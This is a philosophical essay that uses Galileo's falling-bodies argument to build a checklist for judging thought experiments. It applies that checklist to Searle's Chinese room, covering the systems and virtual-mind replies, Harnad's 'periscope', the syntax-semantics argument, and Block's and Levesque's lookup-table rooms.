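1. If w₁ > w₂, then S(w₁) > S(w₂). Heavier bodies fall faster.
2. If S(w₁) > S(w₂), then S(w₁) > S(w₁ + w₂) > S(w₂). The tied pair falls at a speed between those of the two stones.
3. w₁ + w₂ > w₁. The tied pair is heavier than the heavier stone.

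If one stone is heavier than the other, premises 1 and 3 imply that S(w₁ + w₂) > S(w₁), which contradicts premise 2. Galileo does well by Brendel's standards up to this point, because he states the theory he is testing and changes one thing, by tying the stones together. But the contradiction shows only that at least one premise is false, and Galileo rejects the first without showing that the others are true.

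Schrenk defends Aristotle by asking whether the tied stones are one body or two. If they are one body, it has its own natural speed and no slower part to hold it back, so premise 2 is false. If they are still two bodies, nothing has the combined weight, so premise 3 is false. Galileo doesn't say which they are, so his scenario leaves out a detail that matters. Galileo's own text also suggests a rule that Aristotle's defenders could use. Salviati says that a handful of hemp adds to a stone's weight when both rest on a balance, but not when they are falling, so a defender could say that two stones become one body only if they are joined at rest.

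Varying the connection between the stones reveals an implausible consequence of this defence. In a version by the philosopher Simon Blackburn, the falling body is a dumbbell whose bar gets thinner until it breaks. On Aristotle's view, a dumbbell made from Galileo's two stones falls at a speed of twelve while the last thread holds, and its ends should slow to eight and four when the thread snaps. Schrenk admits that this is almost unbelievable, and that anyone who tested the rule about joining stones at rest would find it false. But he points out that Salviati promised to do without a test. Galileo's refutation is therefore very strong if readers may also assume that snapping a thread doesn't suddenly change how fast things fall. They know this from experience, which Brendel would expect to be the source of their intuition.

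Galileo's further conclusion, that all bodies fall at the same speed, needs more assumptions. Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, calls it "perfectly obvious" once Aristotle's theory is gone. He considers it knowledge of nature that comes from an intuition rather like sight, not from experience. He argues that Galileo used no new data, and that the result is not a truth of logic, because red things might have fallen faster than blue ones. But this possibility also counts against Brown, because if colour could affect how fast things fall, showing that weight doesn't affect it is not enough to show that everything falls at the same speed.

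Cooper identifies the missing assumptions that colour, shape, chemical composition and the like make no difference to how fast bodies fall. These leave only three options: heavier bodies fall faster, lighter bodies fall faster, or all bodies fall at the same speed. The tied stones rule out the first option, and a parallel argument rules out the second. Cooper says that Galileo did not discover the third option by imagining the stones, since it was already one of the possibilities his assumptions left open.

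Historical evidence supports this. El Skaf (2018), in *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment*, shows that Galileo limited the scenario to bodies made of the same material, a restriction that most philosophers ignore. Galileo had used almost the same story around 1590, in a manuscript in which he argued that denser materials fall faster. By 1638 he had given up that theory but kept the thought experiment. If the story could serve two incompatible theories, it cannot have proved either by itself. El Skaf concludes that Galileo used it only to show that weight alone does not cause differences in speed.

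Norton thinks Brown's account also lacks a way to tell true insights from false ones. The argument about the rod and the slot is wrong, although it seems to overthrow one theory and establish another, just as Galileo's does. Brown replies that people trust their eyesight even though it sometimes misleads them too. But people know a good deal about when eyesight fails, such as in poor light or at a distance. Norton says nobody has even a basic account of the kind of perception Brown describes, whereas a critic can find a false premise without such an account.

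### Five questions

In *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead But Not Yet Buried*, the computer scientist Robert Damper found it remarkable that philosophers had rarely examined the Chinese room in light of thought experiments in general. Dennett's and Brendel's standards can be combined into a checklist for doing so.

1. What argument does the story serve? Write out the premises and the conclusion, and mark the premise that the verdict supports. One counterexample can refute a universal claim, but a story needs much more help to establish one. Galileo's stones count against Aristotle's view far more strongly than they support equal fall.

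2. Is the scenario specified? When the author has left out a detail, fill it in each way that the story allows. The omission is harmless if the verdict stays the same. If the verdict changes, the author has to choose a version and defend it. If nobody can tell what the completed case would be like, then readers have nothing definite to judge.

3. Does the verdict stay the same when irrelevant details change? This is Dennett's test of turning the knobs, applied first to details that the author's own claims make irrelevant. If the verdict changes, either the story is at fault or the author's claim is too broad.

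4. Which assumptions does the argument need? List the background assumptions that lead from the verdict to the conclusion, and ask whether an opponent would accept them. An argument can be valid and still persuade nobody if it relies on an assumption that only people who already agree with the conclusion would accept.

5. Is the intuition reliable? The strength of the feeling doesn't answer this. It is better to ask whether people have experience of similar cases and whether they are known to misjudge them. Cooper adds that when philosophers use imagined cases to find out what our intuitions are, they explore the consequences of what we already believe and learn nothing new about the world. An intuition about whether something understands might likewise show only how people use the word.

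If a thought experiment fails on one of these questions, its conclusion may still be true. The Roman poet Lucretius argued that space is infinite by imagining someone throwing a spear at its edge. Either the spear flies on, so there is more space ahead, or it is stopped by something beyond the edge, which must also be in space. Lucretius assumed that a finite space must have an edge, but the surface of a sphere is finite and has none. His argument fails on the fourth question, but cosmologists still don't know whether space is infinite.

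## Writing out the argument and finding what the story must support

Philosophers have drawn two arguments from the Chinese room. The shorter one uses Searle's story as a counterexample to strong AI. The other, which Searle published in 1984, uses the story to support a general claim about syntax and semantics. Both arguments work only if the story shows more than that a man in a room fails to understand Chinese.

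### The narrow argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the shorter version the narrow argument. In it, C is a program for conversing fluently in Chinese, and a computing system is anything, human or not, that can run a program.

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program C such that any computing system that runs C thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run C without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
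3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 only spells out what strong AI claims, so the story has to support premise 2. It doesn't matter that nobody has built the room, because a merely possible case can refute the claim that running the right program is enough for understanding.

One room is not enough, however. In a post to an online discussion group, *Re: No more Chinese rooms, please?*, Chalmers (1990) put the two positions into logical form. With "understands" in place of his "is intelligent", P for programs and S for physical systems, they are:

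- Strong AI: ∃P ∀S (S runs P → S understands). Some program gives understanding to everything that runs it.
- Searle: ∀P ∃S (S runs P and S does not understand). For every program, something could run it without understanding.

If Searle had described a man following one rulebook, an opponent could say that Searle had picked the wrong program. Searle therefore lets the operator have "any formal program you like". His story is a template for making a counterexample to whatever program an opponent proposes, and it works only if the verdict would be the same for every program.

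Chalmers also thought that "S understands" might be too strong a reading of strong AI. People disagree about whether a brain, a body, or only a person understands English, and a supporter of strong AI can avoid the issue by saying that S *produces* understanding. Schank's own claims had varied about what does the understanding. The title of a 1978 paper credited his group's computer with understanding, while the text credited the program, SAM.

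This small change of verb makes Searle's task harder. He now has to show that the program could run without anyone or anything understanding Chinese as a result. His support for premise 2 then has three steps:

- 2a. The operator runs C and does not understand Chinese.
- 2b. If the operator does not understand Chinese, nothing in the room does.
- 2c. So C can run without producing any understanding of Chinese.

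The story makes 2a very plausible. But it gives no reason for 2b, and most of the early critics attacked that step.

### The systems reply and the memorised room

According to the systems reply, the man is only part of the system that runs the program. The system also includes the ledger of rules, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols, and the reply holds that the whole system understands the story. The philosopher Georges Rey compared the man to a computer's central processing unit, the component that carries out instructions. Someone can think that a computer understands Chinese without thinking that its processor does so on its own.

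Searle found the reply so implausible that he was embarrassed to answer it. If a man doesn't understand Chinese, he asked, how could the man together with some bits of paper understand it? But he also gave an argument. Suppose the man memorises the rules and symbols, does all the calculations in his head, and works outdoors instead of in the room. He now contains the entire system, yet he doesn't know that any of the symbols refer to hamburgers. Searle concluded that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, because it is just a part of him.

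The philosopher Jack Copeland, who calls the operator Clerk, objected to the logic of both versions. In an example that Damper quotes, Clerk may have no taxable assets in Japan even though the organisation he belongs to has some. Similarly, Searle can't conclude that the room doesn't understand Chinese just because Clerk doesn't. Copeland doesn't claim that the room does understand it.

Having the man memorise the rules reverses Searle's inference, which now runs from what the whole man lacks to what a part of him lacks. Searle therefore needs the principle that if you can't do something, no part of you can do it either. This is false in general, since a man can't fit inside a matchbox but his finger can. Copeland gives an example closer to thinking. A module in someone's brain might solve tensor equations, a kind of advanced mathematics, to help them catch a cricket ball, even though they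 couldn't solve such equations on paper.

Damper replies that the example about assets is a poor match for the room, because company law creates organisations that can own things as individuals do. But Copeland is giving a counterexample to a pattern of inference, and for that the organisation needs only to have assets that Clerk lacks. Damper's reply would be a good objection if Copeland were arguing by analogy that the room understands Chinese. It also suggests a better defence of Searle, which is to give up the general pattern and argue that understanding, unlike owning assets, can't belong to a whole unless it belongs to the part that does the work.

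That defence fails on Searle's own view of the brain. He thinks brains produce understanding, and presumably no single neuron understands anything. The philosopher David Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and knew what it was doing as it absorbed and released neurotransmitters. The neurons might find it incredible that their joint activity produced someone who understood English. If they all thought in Chinese, Cole could still understand English and no Chinese. So even when the parts of a system have minds, the whole may understand something they don't.

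Searle's defenders have more arguments available in the memorised version, some of them supplied by Dennett. When he distinguished enjoying pizza from digesting it, Dennett argued that only whole persons understand things. If he is right, no mere part of the operator can understand Chinese, and the operator is the only person the story mentions. A critic who accepts this must say that memorising the rules would create a second person. In his 1980 commentary, which Damper quotes, Dennett suggested that the memorised version might indeed involve two people in one body, or one person "engulfed within another".

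Even if Copeland's objection holds, Searle has refuted the claim that whatever carries out the steps of the right program comes to understand Chinese. But neither of them has shown whether the larger system understands it.

### Who is begging the question?

Searle also considered a version of the reply in which the man who has memorised everything contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. He answered that the two are "not even remotely alike", because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle comes after which. But this describes what the man knows about the Chinese symbols, and the dispute is about whether the subsystem knows more than he does. If someone asked in Chinese what the story was about, the answer would mention a hamburger. Searle needs a reason to discount that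 answer other than the man's ignorance, which everyone already accepts.

As far as Searle can tell, people credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding only because it has the right inputs, outputs and program, and so passes the Turing test. He designed the example to cast doubt on that evidence. He therefore objects that the systems reply begs the question (assumes what is in dispute) "by insisting without argument that the system must understand Chinese".

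This criticism is fair to some critics, such as the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil, who held that a system with the apparent ability to understand Chinese would have to understand it. That simply denies what Searle is trying to show. The criticism is unfair to Copeland, because he never says that the system understands.

The computer scientist Donald Perlis directed the accusation back at Searle in an electronic debate that Hayes, Harnad and colleagues (1992) published as *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind*. He said that computationalists expect a mind to arise at a higher level from simple operations that are not themselves mental, and that Searle's only argument against this is his opinion that no mind is present except his own. Perlis added that he was pointing out a gap in Searle's disproof, not trying to prove computationalism, so he didn't need to show that a second mind existed.

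Perlis is right that the burden of proof is on Searle, who offered a refutation of strong AI and so has to rule out the possibility that the system understands. If neither side can settle the matter without assuming its own view, neither strong AI nor its denial has been proved.

Searle has another objection that doesn't depend on the burden of proof. His stomach, he says, also has inputs and outputs and processes information at some level of description. If he must credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding, he sees no principled way to deny it to his stomach, heart and liver. The obvious answer for a supporter of strong AI is that the stomach doesn't run C. Strong AI says that the *right* program produces understanding, not that every program does. Searle can resist this answer only by showing that there is no fact about which program a stomach is running, and he did not argue for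 that until the 1990s.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a compromise by Shaffer, who agreed in 2009 that the familiar systems replies beg the question but proposed a weaker one, that understanding emerges from complex syntax in some possible worlds. This reply may help less than it seems to, because if the same program produced understanding in one world but not in another, understanding would depend on something besides the program, as Searle says it does.

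### Virtual minds

According to the virtual mind reply, running the program might create a new mind, and this mind, rather than the whole system of man, rules and paper, would understand Chinese. The new mind would be distinct from both the man and the system. Similarly, a video game character may be quick or stupid, and may speak only English, but none of this is true of the console that runs the game. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested a version of the reply in 1980, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. The philosopher Tim Maudlin later wrote that Searle had "done nothing to discount the possibility of simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities".

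Cole developed the reply in the most detail. If the people outside asked personal questions in Chinese, such as what the answerer had for breakfast, the program and its database would determine the answers. Searle's own memories and opinions would make no difference. Cole concludes that if anyone understands the Chinese questions, it is someone other than the operator.

In 1991 he added a second language. A single program answers Chinese questions in Chinese and Korean questions in Korean. The answers in the two languages show different sets of memories and beliefs, and each apparent speaker denies knowing any of the other's language. Let A be the apparent Chinese speaker, B the apparent Korean speaker and M the machine that runs the program.

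1. A understands Chinese and B does not, so A ≠ B.
2. If A = M and B = M, then A = B.
3. So A and B cannot both be M.

We have no more reason to identify M with one than with the other, so Cole concludes that neither is identical with M. The same reasoning applies whether M is the man or the man together with his rulebooks.

Step 1 assumes that A and B exist and have the abilities they appear to have. But a novelist who knows both languages could write letters from two characters who each know only one, and nobody would conclude that the characters had minds of their own. Cole can reply that the novelist understands the letters, whereas the operator understands none of the answers and so is not their author. Searle would then say that the programmers are the authors, since he holds that people supply whatever meaning a computer's symbols have. But the programmers needn't have foreseen any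 particular question or answer. Cole hasn't shown that the program produces understanding, but he has a good argument that *if* it does, the one who understands isn't the operator, and he needs only that to block step 2b.

Searle first described strong AI as the claim that the programmed computer "really is a mind", and that claim is false even if the virtual mind reply is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this wording is odd in any case. Some computers weigh six pounds and have stereo speakers, so if such a computer were a mind, some minds would too. A supporter of strong AI can drop the claim that the computer is a mind and keep the claim that running the right program produces one, which Searle's story doesn't refute.

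### Harnad and Penrose defend the verdict

The psychologist Stevan Harnad edited the journal that published Searle's article. He first thought the argument trivial and planned a critique, but found the popular objections so bad that he ended up defending it. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, argued that its real target is implementation-independence, the principle that software does the same thing whatever hardware runs it. His reasoning comes to this:

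1. If computationalism is true, being in a mental state is a computational property.
2. All systems that run the same program have the same computational properties.
3. So if one system runs C without understanding Chinese, no system understands Chinese just by running C.
4. Searle could run C, and he would not understand Chinese.
5. So no system understands Chinese just by running C.

Normally nobody can check whether something else has a mind, because nobody can become it. Harnad says computationalists accidentally made an exception. If a mental state is just a computational state, a person can get into the same computational state as the computer and see what it is like. He calls this "Searle's Periscope".

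This improves on Searle's own presentation because it explains why a fact about one man should matter to every computer. It also shows that anyone who says silicon chips running C would understand Chinese, but a man running it would not, must reject step 2 and therefore computationalism. The problem is in step 4, where "Searle" could mean the man who carries out the operations or everything that results from his carrying them out. Searle can see only what the man is aware of through the periscope. Perlis argued that this is the wrong place to look, because higher levels of organisation are not visible from lower ones. Someone could follow low-level rules about dots on a screen and the movements of a motor without ever learning that the result was a brilliant game of chess.

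Harnad denied that this would be chess, since chess needs a player and "there is nobody home". Readers who thought that the two Ruritanians were not playing chess may agree with him. But Perlis's main point doesn't depend on the chess example. Let E be the operator's honest report that he understands no Chinese. If programs can't produce understanding, E is what we should expect. If a program can produce a virtual mind that the operator knows nothing about, E is again what we should expect. In terms of probability,

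P(E | no understanding) ≈ P(E | virtual mind) ≈ 1,

so the report can't count in favour of one hypothesis over the other. It counts heavily against a third hypothesis, that the operator himself would come to understand Chinese, but Perlis doesn't hold that view.

Harnad still thinks the memorised version is decisive, although he admits it isn't a proof. In his exchange with Perlis, he granted that a second mind inside Searle is logically possible but rejected it as far-fetched, because multiple personality is usually caused by things like early abuse, not by memorising symbols. He later wrote that even creationism could survive on such speculations. His point is reasonable for ordinary feats of memory, but nobody has ever memorised a program that could hold a conversation, so those feats are weak evidence about what would happen if someone did.

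Harnad's defence also works only if understanding is a conscious state. A man can report truthfully on what he consciously understands, but his report is weaker evidence about anything else that may be happening in him. Harnad accepts this and argues that a lifetime of unconscious correspondence in Chinese wouldn't be what people mean by understanding a language. But Searle's 1980 story leaves out this extra premise about experience.

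The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose defended Searle by imagining a room the size of India, with Indians doing the processing. He found it very implausible that some "disembodied" understanding could accompany a person's work on the algorithm without affecting that person's consciousness at all. "Disembodied" is a loaded word, because a virtual mind would depend on physical activity, here the work of an enormous number of people. Cole's conscious neurons could use the same reasoning to doubt that their owner understands English, since that understanding affects none of their private thoughts. Penrose reports a strong intuition against virtual minds but gives no new reason to trust it.

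The defences by Harnad and Penrose leave Searle with an argument from implausibility. If it seems very unlikely that following rules could produce a second mind, the room is evidence against computationalism but doesn't refute it. The strength of that evidence depends on how reliable the impression is.

### Is the operator running the program?

Pat Hayes attacked premise 2 on different grounds. He argued that a programmer who checks code by working through it with pencil and paper is only simulating a computer that runs the code, not running it himself. The operator does the same. He reads the rules, understands them and decides to obey, and he could choose to stop at any moment. In a computer, the program causes the hardware to change from one state to the next, and the hardware doesn't read or obey anything. On this view the operator never runs C, so his failure to understand Chinese is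 irrelevant.

The other participants in the 1992 debate were not persuaded. The philosopher Ned Block said that deciding to obey a set of rules is one way of becoming a mechanism that follows them. Perlis said that people can interrupt a computer program too, and that the program was still running until they did. Harnad asked why it should matter whether a finger or a machine moves the beads of an abacus, if the beads go through the same positions for the same reasons.

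Hayes did have a motive beyond winning the argument. A theory of how minds arise from matter can't assume a mind among the working parts, and the operator is one. But this limit on explanations doesn't show that a system containing a mind can't run a program. Turing modelled digital computers on people working from rulebooks, so it would be strange if those people weren't computing. If Hayes were right anyway, Searle's argument would show nothing about machines, only that people can simulate a program by hand without acquiring the abilities of a computer that runs it.

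### The argument from syntax and semantics

From 1984 Searle put a more abstract argument first:

1. Programs are purely formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantic content.
4. Therefore programs by themselves are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds.

Here the story supports premise 3, because the operator has all the relevant syntax and still doesn't learn from it what the symbols mean. But this only shows that the syntax gives no meaning to *him*. Copeland's and Cole's objections apply again, because someone who thinks that the system or a virtual mind understands Chinese will say that the syntax has produced semantics there.

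Searle sometimes relies on the story less than this. He later called it a logical truth that syntax is not semantics, and in one sense it is. When logicians invent a formal language, they choose the symbols and the rules for combining them, and then specify separately what the symbols stand for, because the rules alone don't determine it. Searle needs the story only if premise 3 also covers working machines.

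Chalmers's 1990 post contains a parody of the argument that shows why this matters. Lightly shortened, it runs:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Cakes are crumbly.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
4. Therefore following the right recipe cannot be sufficient to produce a cake.

The premises are true in the sense that a page of instructions is not crumbly, but cooks make cakes from recipes every day. The mistake is to assume that what is true of the recipe is also true of the activity of following it, which involves flour, heat and a cook. Likewise, a program is a formal object, but a running program is a physical process in which one state causes another. Dennett made the same point about a program lying on a shelf, which can't even add two numbers.

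Searle's conclusion is therefore ambiguous. If "programs by themselves" means the instructions, the argument is sound but harmless, because nobody thinks a printout understands Chinese. If it means running programs, premise 1 is false as stated, since a running program has physical properties as well as formal ones. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, quotes Searle's later definition of strong AI, which is about a programmed digital computer "with the right inputs and outputs", so the harmless reading doesn't contradict strong AI. Melnyk (1996) also criticized the first premise. He thought the argument was probably sound on one account of what it is for a machine to run a program, but that on another account it was not obvious that the premises could be combined to reach Searle's conclusion.

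Searle's 1980 article offers a reply to this. He knew that computers have physical properties, but he thought that strong AI had made them irrelevant. The same program can run on chips, on water pipes or in a man's head, so a property that chips have and water pipes lack can't come from the program. He said that formal features by themselves can only produce the next stage of the formalism when the machine is running. A defender can also point out that programs, unlike recipes, don't name the materials to use. Someone who followed a cake recipe with sand in place of flour wouldn't get a cake.

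This reply saves the argument if Searle rewrites two premises. Premise 1 becomes the claim that systems running the same program may share only a certain pattern of causes and effects among their states. Premise 3 becomes the claim that no such pattern is sufficient for semantics. The conclusion that running a program is not sufficient for a mind now follows and contradicts strong AI.

But the new third premise is the denial of computationalism, no longer a logical truth about uninterpreted symbols. Dennett held the opposite, that reorganising how an object's states depend on one another is what could give it a mind. Chalmers later distinguished properties that depend only on a system's organisation from those that also depend on its material. Crumbliness belongs to the second group, and the two sides disagree about which group understanding belongs to. To defend the new premise, Searle has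 to go back to the operator and argue that nothing else in the room understands, so the 1984 argument does not let him avoid step 2b of the narrow argument.

If the recipe parody succeeds, the only conclusion left is that a program's text doesn't contain a mind, which is true but modest. If Searle's reply succeeds, the longer argument is exactly as strong as the shorter one.

In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) added a fourth premise to the argument, that brains cause minds. He inferred that anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to those of brains, that an artificial brain couldn't get those powers just by running a program, and that human brains don't produce minds solely by running one. The last two claims depend on his earlier conclusion about programs, so they share all its weaknesses. The first is weaker than it sounds, because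 "equal" means only equal in the ability to cause minds, and Searle allows that silicon chips or vacuum tubes might have that ability.

### What a sound argument would rule out

If every objection fails, Searle has shown that running a program is never sufficient for understanding. Harnad agrees with that conclusion but thinks Searle inferred too much from it. Even if cognition can't be *just* computation, it may still be partly computation, and a machine that combined a program with other processes might understand Chinese. The operator couldn't test such a machine by imitating it, because following the program would reproduce only part of what it does.

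The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Searle's phrase "strong AI" can mean either that thought is essentially computation or that computers really think. Searle's argument is directed at the first claim. Rejecting that claim doesn't commit someone to Searle's alternative, weak AI, on which computers merely simulate thought. If thought requires something besides the right program, a particular computer might have that too, and its intelligent behaviour would still be some evidence that it did.

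Searle agreed in 1980 that we would find it irresistible to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he said we would have no reason to keep that belief once we learned that a formal program accounted for everything the robot did. This is a claim about what counts as evidence for a mind. It may be right, but Searle needs it in addition to his claim that programs are not sufficient for having a mind, because a thing can have a mind that its program doesn't explain.

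## Filling in the missing details of the room

Searle's argument works only if the verdict is the same for every possible program, but his story doesn't describe any particular program. The operator has rules that produce perfect Chinese, and readers must imagine what those rules are like. The second question on the checklist is whether this omission matters, which depends on whether imagining different rules changes the verdict.

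### Damper's charge and two defences

Damper thinks the gap explains why the debate over the Chinese room has gone on for so long. He borrows the diagnosis from the philosopher Roy Sorensen, who used "undersupposing" for the mistake of describing an imagined case in too little detail. Readers then add their own details without noticing. If they add different ones, they may argue even though they are discussing different cases, or agree only in words.

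Damper says Searle left out "everything". Searle doesn't say how the program works, how it stores its knowledge of the world or how it handles a question that depends on an earlier one. Damper expects Searle to reply that AI researchers should supply these details, since they are the ones who claim that machines understand. But Searle chose Schank's group, whose scripts could never have passed the Turing test, and nobody else could supply the details either when Damper wrote in the early 2000s.

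Damper also quotes two defenders of the scenario. One of them, James Robert Brown, replying to Wilkes's doubts about imaginary cases, held that Searle gives enough background information to make the room legitimate in principle. Damper complains that Brown offers no argument for this, but one is easy to supply. Most people have followed instructions they didn't see the point of, and most have looked at writing in a language they can't read, so the operator is only doing two familiar things at once.

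The other defender is the philosopher John Preston, who co-edited a 2002 collection on the room. He begins by clearing away misunderstandings, among them the complaint that the scenario is unrealistic. He thinks it is irrelevant in principle that no human could work fast enough or memorise the program, just as it is irrelevant that nobody could ride on a beam of light.

Preston's point is a good answer to people who reject the room as impossible, but Damper's main complaint is that the room is underspecified. Stevin's frictionless wedge is also impossible, yet readers know everything they need to know about it. When a story is underspecified, they don't know what they are supposed to be judging.

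### What Searle leaves open

Searle's descriptions of the rules vary. In 1980, he described rules that correlate one batch of writing with another. In *Can Computers Think?* (Searle, 1984), the operator has baskets of symbols, and under a sample rule he takes a certain sign from one basket and puts it next to a sign from another. This suggests a simple procedure for pairing shapes, which is easy to picture but not a plausible way to hold a conversation.

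The conversation itself is just as vague. David Cole complained, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Searle always leaves it seriously underspecified. Schank's programs answered a few questions about what other people did in a restaurant. A real conversation might include "How tall are you?" or "What is your attitude toward Mao?", and the program can't answer these until someone decides who is supposed to be speaking. (Cole's argument that the speaker would be a different person from the operator starts from such questions.)

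It is also unclear how good the answers have to be. The computer scientist Hector Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), distinguishes convincing someone that they are talking to a Chinese person from convincing them that their Chinese is being understood. A foreigner who has studied the language for years may manage only the second. A program that has to pass for a native speaker would need to be able to talk about a childhood and know everything else that people learn by growing up somewhere.

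Another detail is what the operator can remember or write down between questions. Damper's example is "what was the question that I asked just before the last one?" A book that pairs each question with a fixed answer can't answer this, because the right answer depends on the conversation so far. The operator must keep a record, but in Searle's original description he has no paper for notes. The scratch paper and pencils first appear when Searle states the systems reply. They change what a reader pictures, and a supporter of the systems reply has more to cite in its favor if the room contains a growing pile of notes about the story and the questioner than if it contains a fixed phrase book.

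Finally, Searle claims to know what being the operator would be like, and expects his readers to know too. Damper doubts this, especially in the version where the operator has memorised everything and works outdoors. He compares the problem to Thomas Nagel's question of what it is like to be a bat, which people can answer only in outline because their own experience is too different. He also recalls learning multiplication tables by rote as a child. The more he used them to solve problems, the more he felt he understood multiplication, and he wonders whether an operator who had memorised the rules might have a similar experience.

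Damper admits that the comparison is imperfect because a child, unlike the operator, has a teacher and knows what the tables are for. His doubt seems excessive when the operator works inside the room, since each step is an ordinary act such as matching a shape or copying a sign. The doubt is much more reasonable for the memorised version, since people can't work out what that would be like by scaling up the experience of learning a times table.

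### A book that lists every answer

The simplest way to complete the story is to make the rule book a list of replies. Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers record every conversation that fits in an hour of typing and in which one party makes only sensible remarks. To keep the replies consistent, they imitate a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the interrogator types again, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences. Since it always matches the whole exchange, it could answer Damper's question about the earlier question.

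Block's machine would reply sensibly to anything, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block remarks that a person who understands only English could do the same thing by memorising responses in Chinese, which is a version of the Chinese room where the rule book is a list of responses.

Searle's verdict is very plausible for this book. When Damper discussed the room with his students, many were persuaded that any intelligence in it belonged to the manual written by a knowledgeable engineer, and here they would be nearly right. But Block used his machine to argue, against behaviourism, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. Supporters of strong AI can agree, since they needn't accept a list of answers as the right program. Block also denied that every machine merely displays its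 designers' intelligence. He thought a machine built with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own.

The list is also absurdly large. Suppose it only has to give a reply to each message of 100 characters, and messages use a stock of 3,000 characters. The number of entries is

3,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10^(100 × 3.477) ≈ 5 × 10³⁴⁷,

or about 10³⁴⁸. Most of these strings are gibberish. But if only ten characters on average could sensibly come next at each point, 10¹⁰⁰ messages would remain, and a common estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10⁸⁰. Taking one earlier message into account makes matters much worse, because the book then needs an entry for every pair of messages. That squares the original figure, to about 10⁶⁹⁵.

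Block considered this objection to his own machine. He assumed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word English sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He replied that his machine only had to be logically possible, because behaviourists were making a claim about the concept of intelligence. He also suggested that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes could fit into a space the size of a human head.

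The reply is effective against a claim about concepts, but it does little to help Searle's argument. Some readers accept his verdict because they picture the operator copying out answers that someone else prepared. They are right that such a room wouldn't understand Chinese, but no real room could hold a book of all those answers, and people who believe in strong AI could agree that this room understands nothing without giving up their view.

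### Levesque's summation room

Levesque uses the size of the list in an argument against Searle's verdict. Nobody can say what a complete rule book for Chinese would be like, so he replaces the conversation with a simpler task that people can analyse. A person who can't add sits in a room, receives twenty ten-digit numbers and has to hand back their total.

Book A has a chapter for each possible first number, a section for each possible second number, and so on through twenty levels, with the total printed at the last level. Someone who uses Book A produces correct totals without adding. However, the book has (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, which Levesque generously puts at about 10¹⁰⁰.

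Book B is a pamphlet. It contains a table with 100 entries, one for each pair of single digits, and four procedures:

1. Look up two digits in the table.
2. Use three such lookups to combine a digit with a three-digit running total.
3. Repeat the second procedure for all twenty digits in a column.
4. Work through the ten columns from right to left, carrying what is left over each time.

The job takes 600 lookups (3 × 20 × 10), which a patient person could finish in an afternoon. The procedures never mention addition, but they are close to what children learn at school. Levesque concludes that anyone who memorises Book B has learned to add.

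A person can look sums up in a very large table and still be adding. In Book C, the person has a device that stores the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, which Levesque thought was at the limit of what engineers could build. The person feeds in the numbers one after another and keeps track of what carries over. Levesque counts this as addition too, in base ten billion instead of base ten. But if the person had only two ten-digit numbers to add and did it with a single lookup, Levesque would say that he wasn't adding, since one lookup doesn't even suggest a general method for longer lists.

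He argues that any book small enough to exist must break the numbers into pieces, work on the pieces and combine the results, and that any such procedure that works for all lists is a way of adding. If nobody can fake twenty-number sums, he sees no reason to think anyone could fake an unrestricted conversation in Chinese. Searle would then be wrong about the version in which the man memorises the book, because a man who had learned a book that could really exist would know Chinese.

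Levesque makes a persuasive case about addition, though he doesn't prove that no devious alternative exists. His step from addition to Chinese is much weaker. He grants that a person using Book B may never have heard of addition, and that the book could use unfamiliar signs in place of the digits. Such a person would process the signs correctly but couldn't use them to work out how many apples he had after buying three and then four. We would naturally say that he can carry out addition but doesn't know what the signs mean, and Searle says much the same about his operator. Levesque compares the case to Bob, who speaks French but doesn't know that it is Alice's first language, and so can speak her first language without knowing that he can. But Bob, unlike the operator, knows what the words he uses mean.

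The summation room is more useful for showing a narrower point, that two people in otherwise identical rooms can hand out identical totals while doing different things, because their books differ. "He is only looking up the answers" could be true of one person and misleading about the other. So a reader needs to know something about the book to say what is going on in Searle's room.

### Scripts, simulated brains and trained networks

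A book of Schank's scripts would be small enough to exist. It is also easy to accept that nothing in the room understands, since the operator could find "Lobster" in the restaurant script without anything in the room knowing what a lobster is. But the book wouldn't help the operator answer a question about Mao, so the room would fail the test. Searle needs readers to be confident that a program that passes the test doesn't understand, and picturing scripts only makes them confident about one that fails.

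Searle considered a very different book in reply to critics who suggested simulating the brain of a Chinese speaker. In this version, the book tells the man which valves to open and close in a system of water pipes. Each connection corresponds to a synapse in the speaker's brain, and the answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that it would be absurd to think the two together do. In his view, the pipes copy the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce mental states.

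The man's ignorance is as obvious here as in the original room, but the rest of the verdict is harder to accept. When the real speaker thinks about a hamburger, some pattern of firing in her brain distinguishes that thought from a thought about soup, and the pipes have a matching pattern. Readers must decide whether understanding depends on the pattern or on what it is made of, which is the question the room was meant to answer. Block becomes less confident at a similar point. He imagines a computer that mimics a person by calculating the path of every particle in their body, and says it is not intelligent, but admits that this "takes some discussion". He then describes a more feasible machine that does the same with neurons. He calls such devices only "arguably" unintelligent, though he did not hedge about the toaster.

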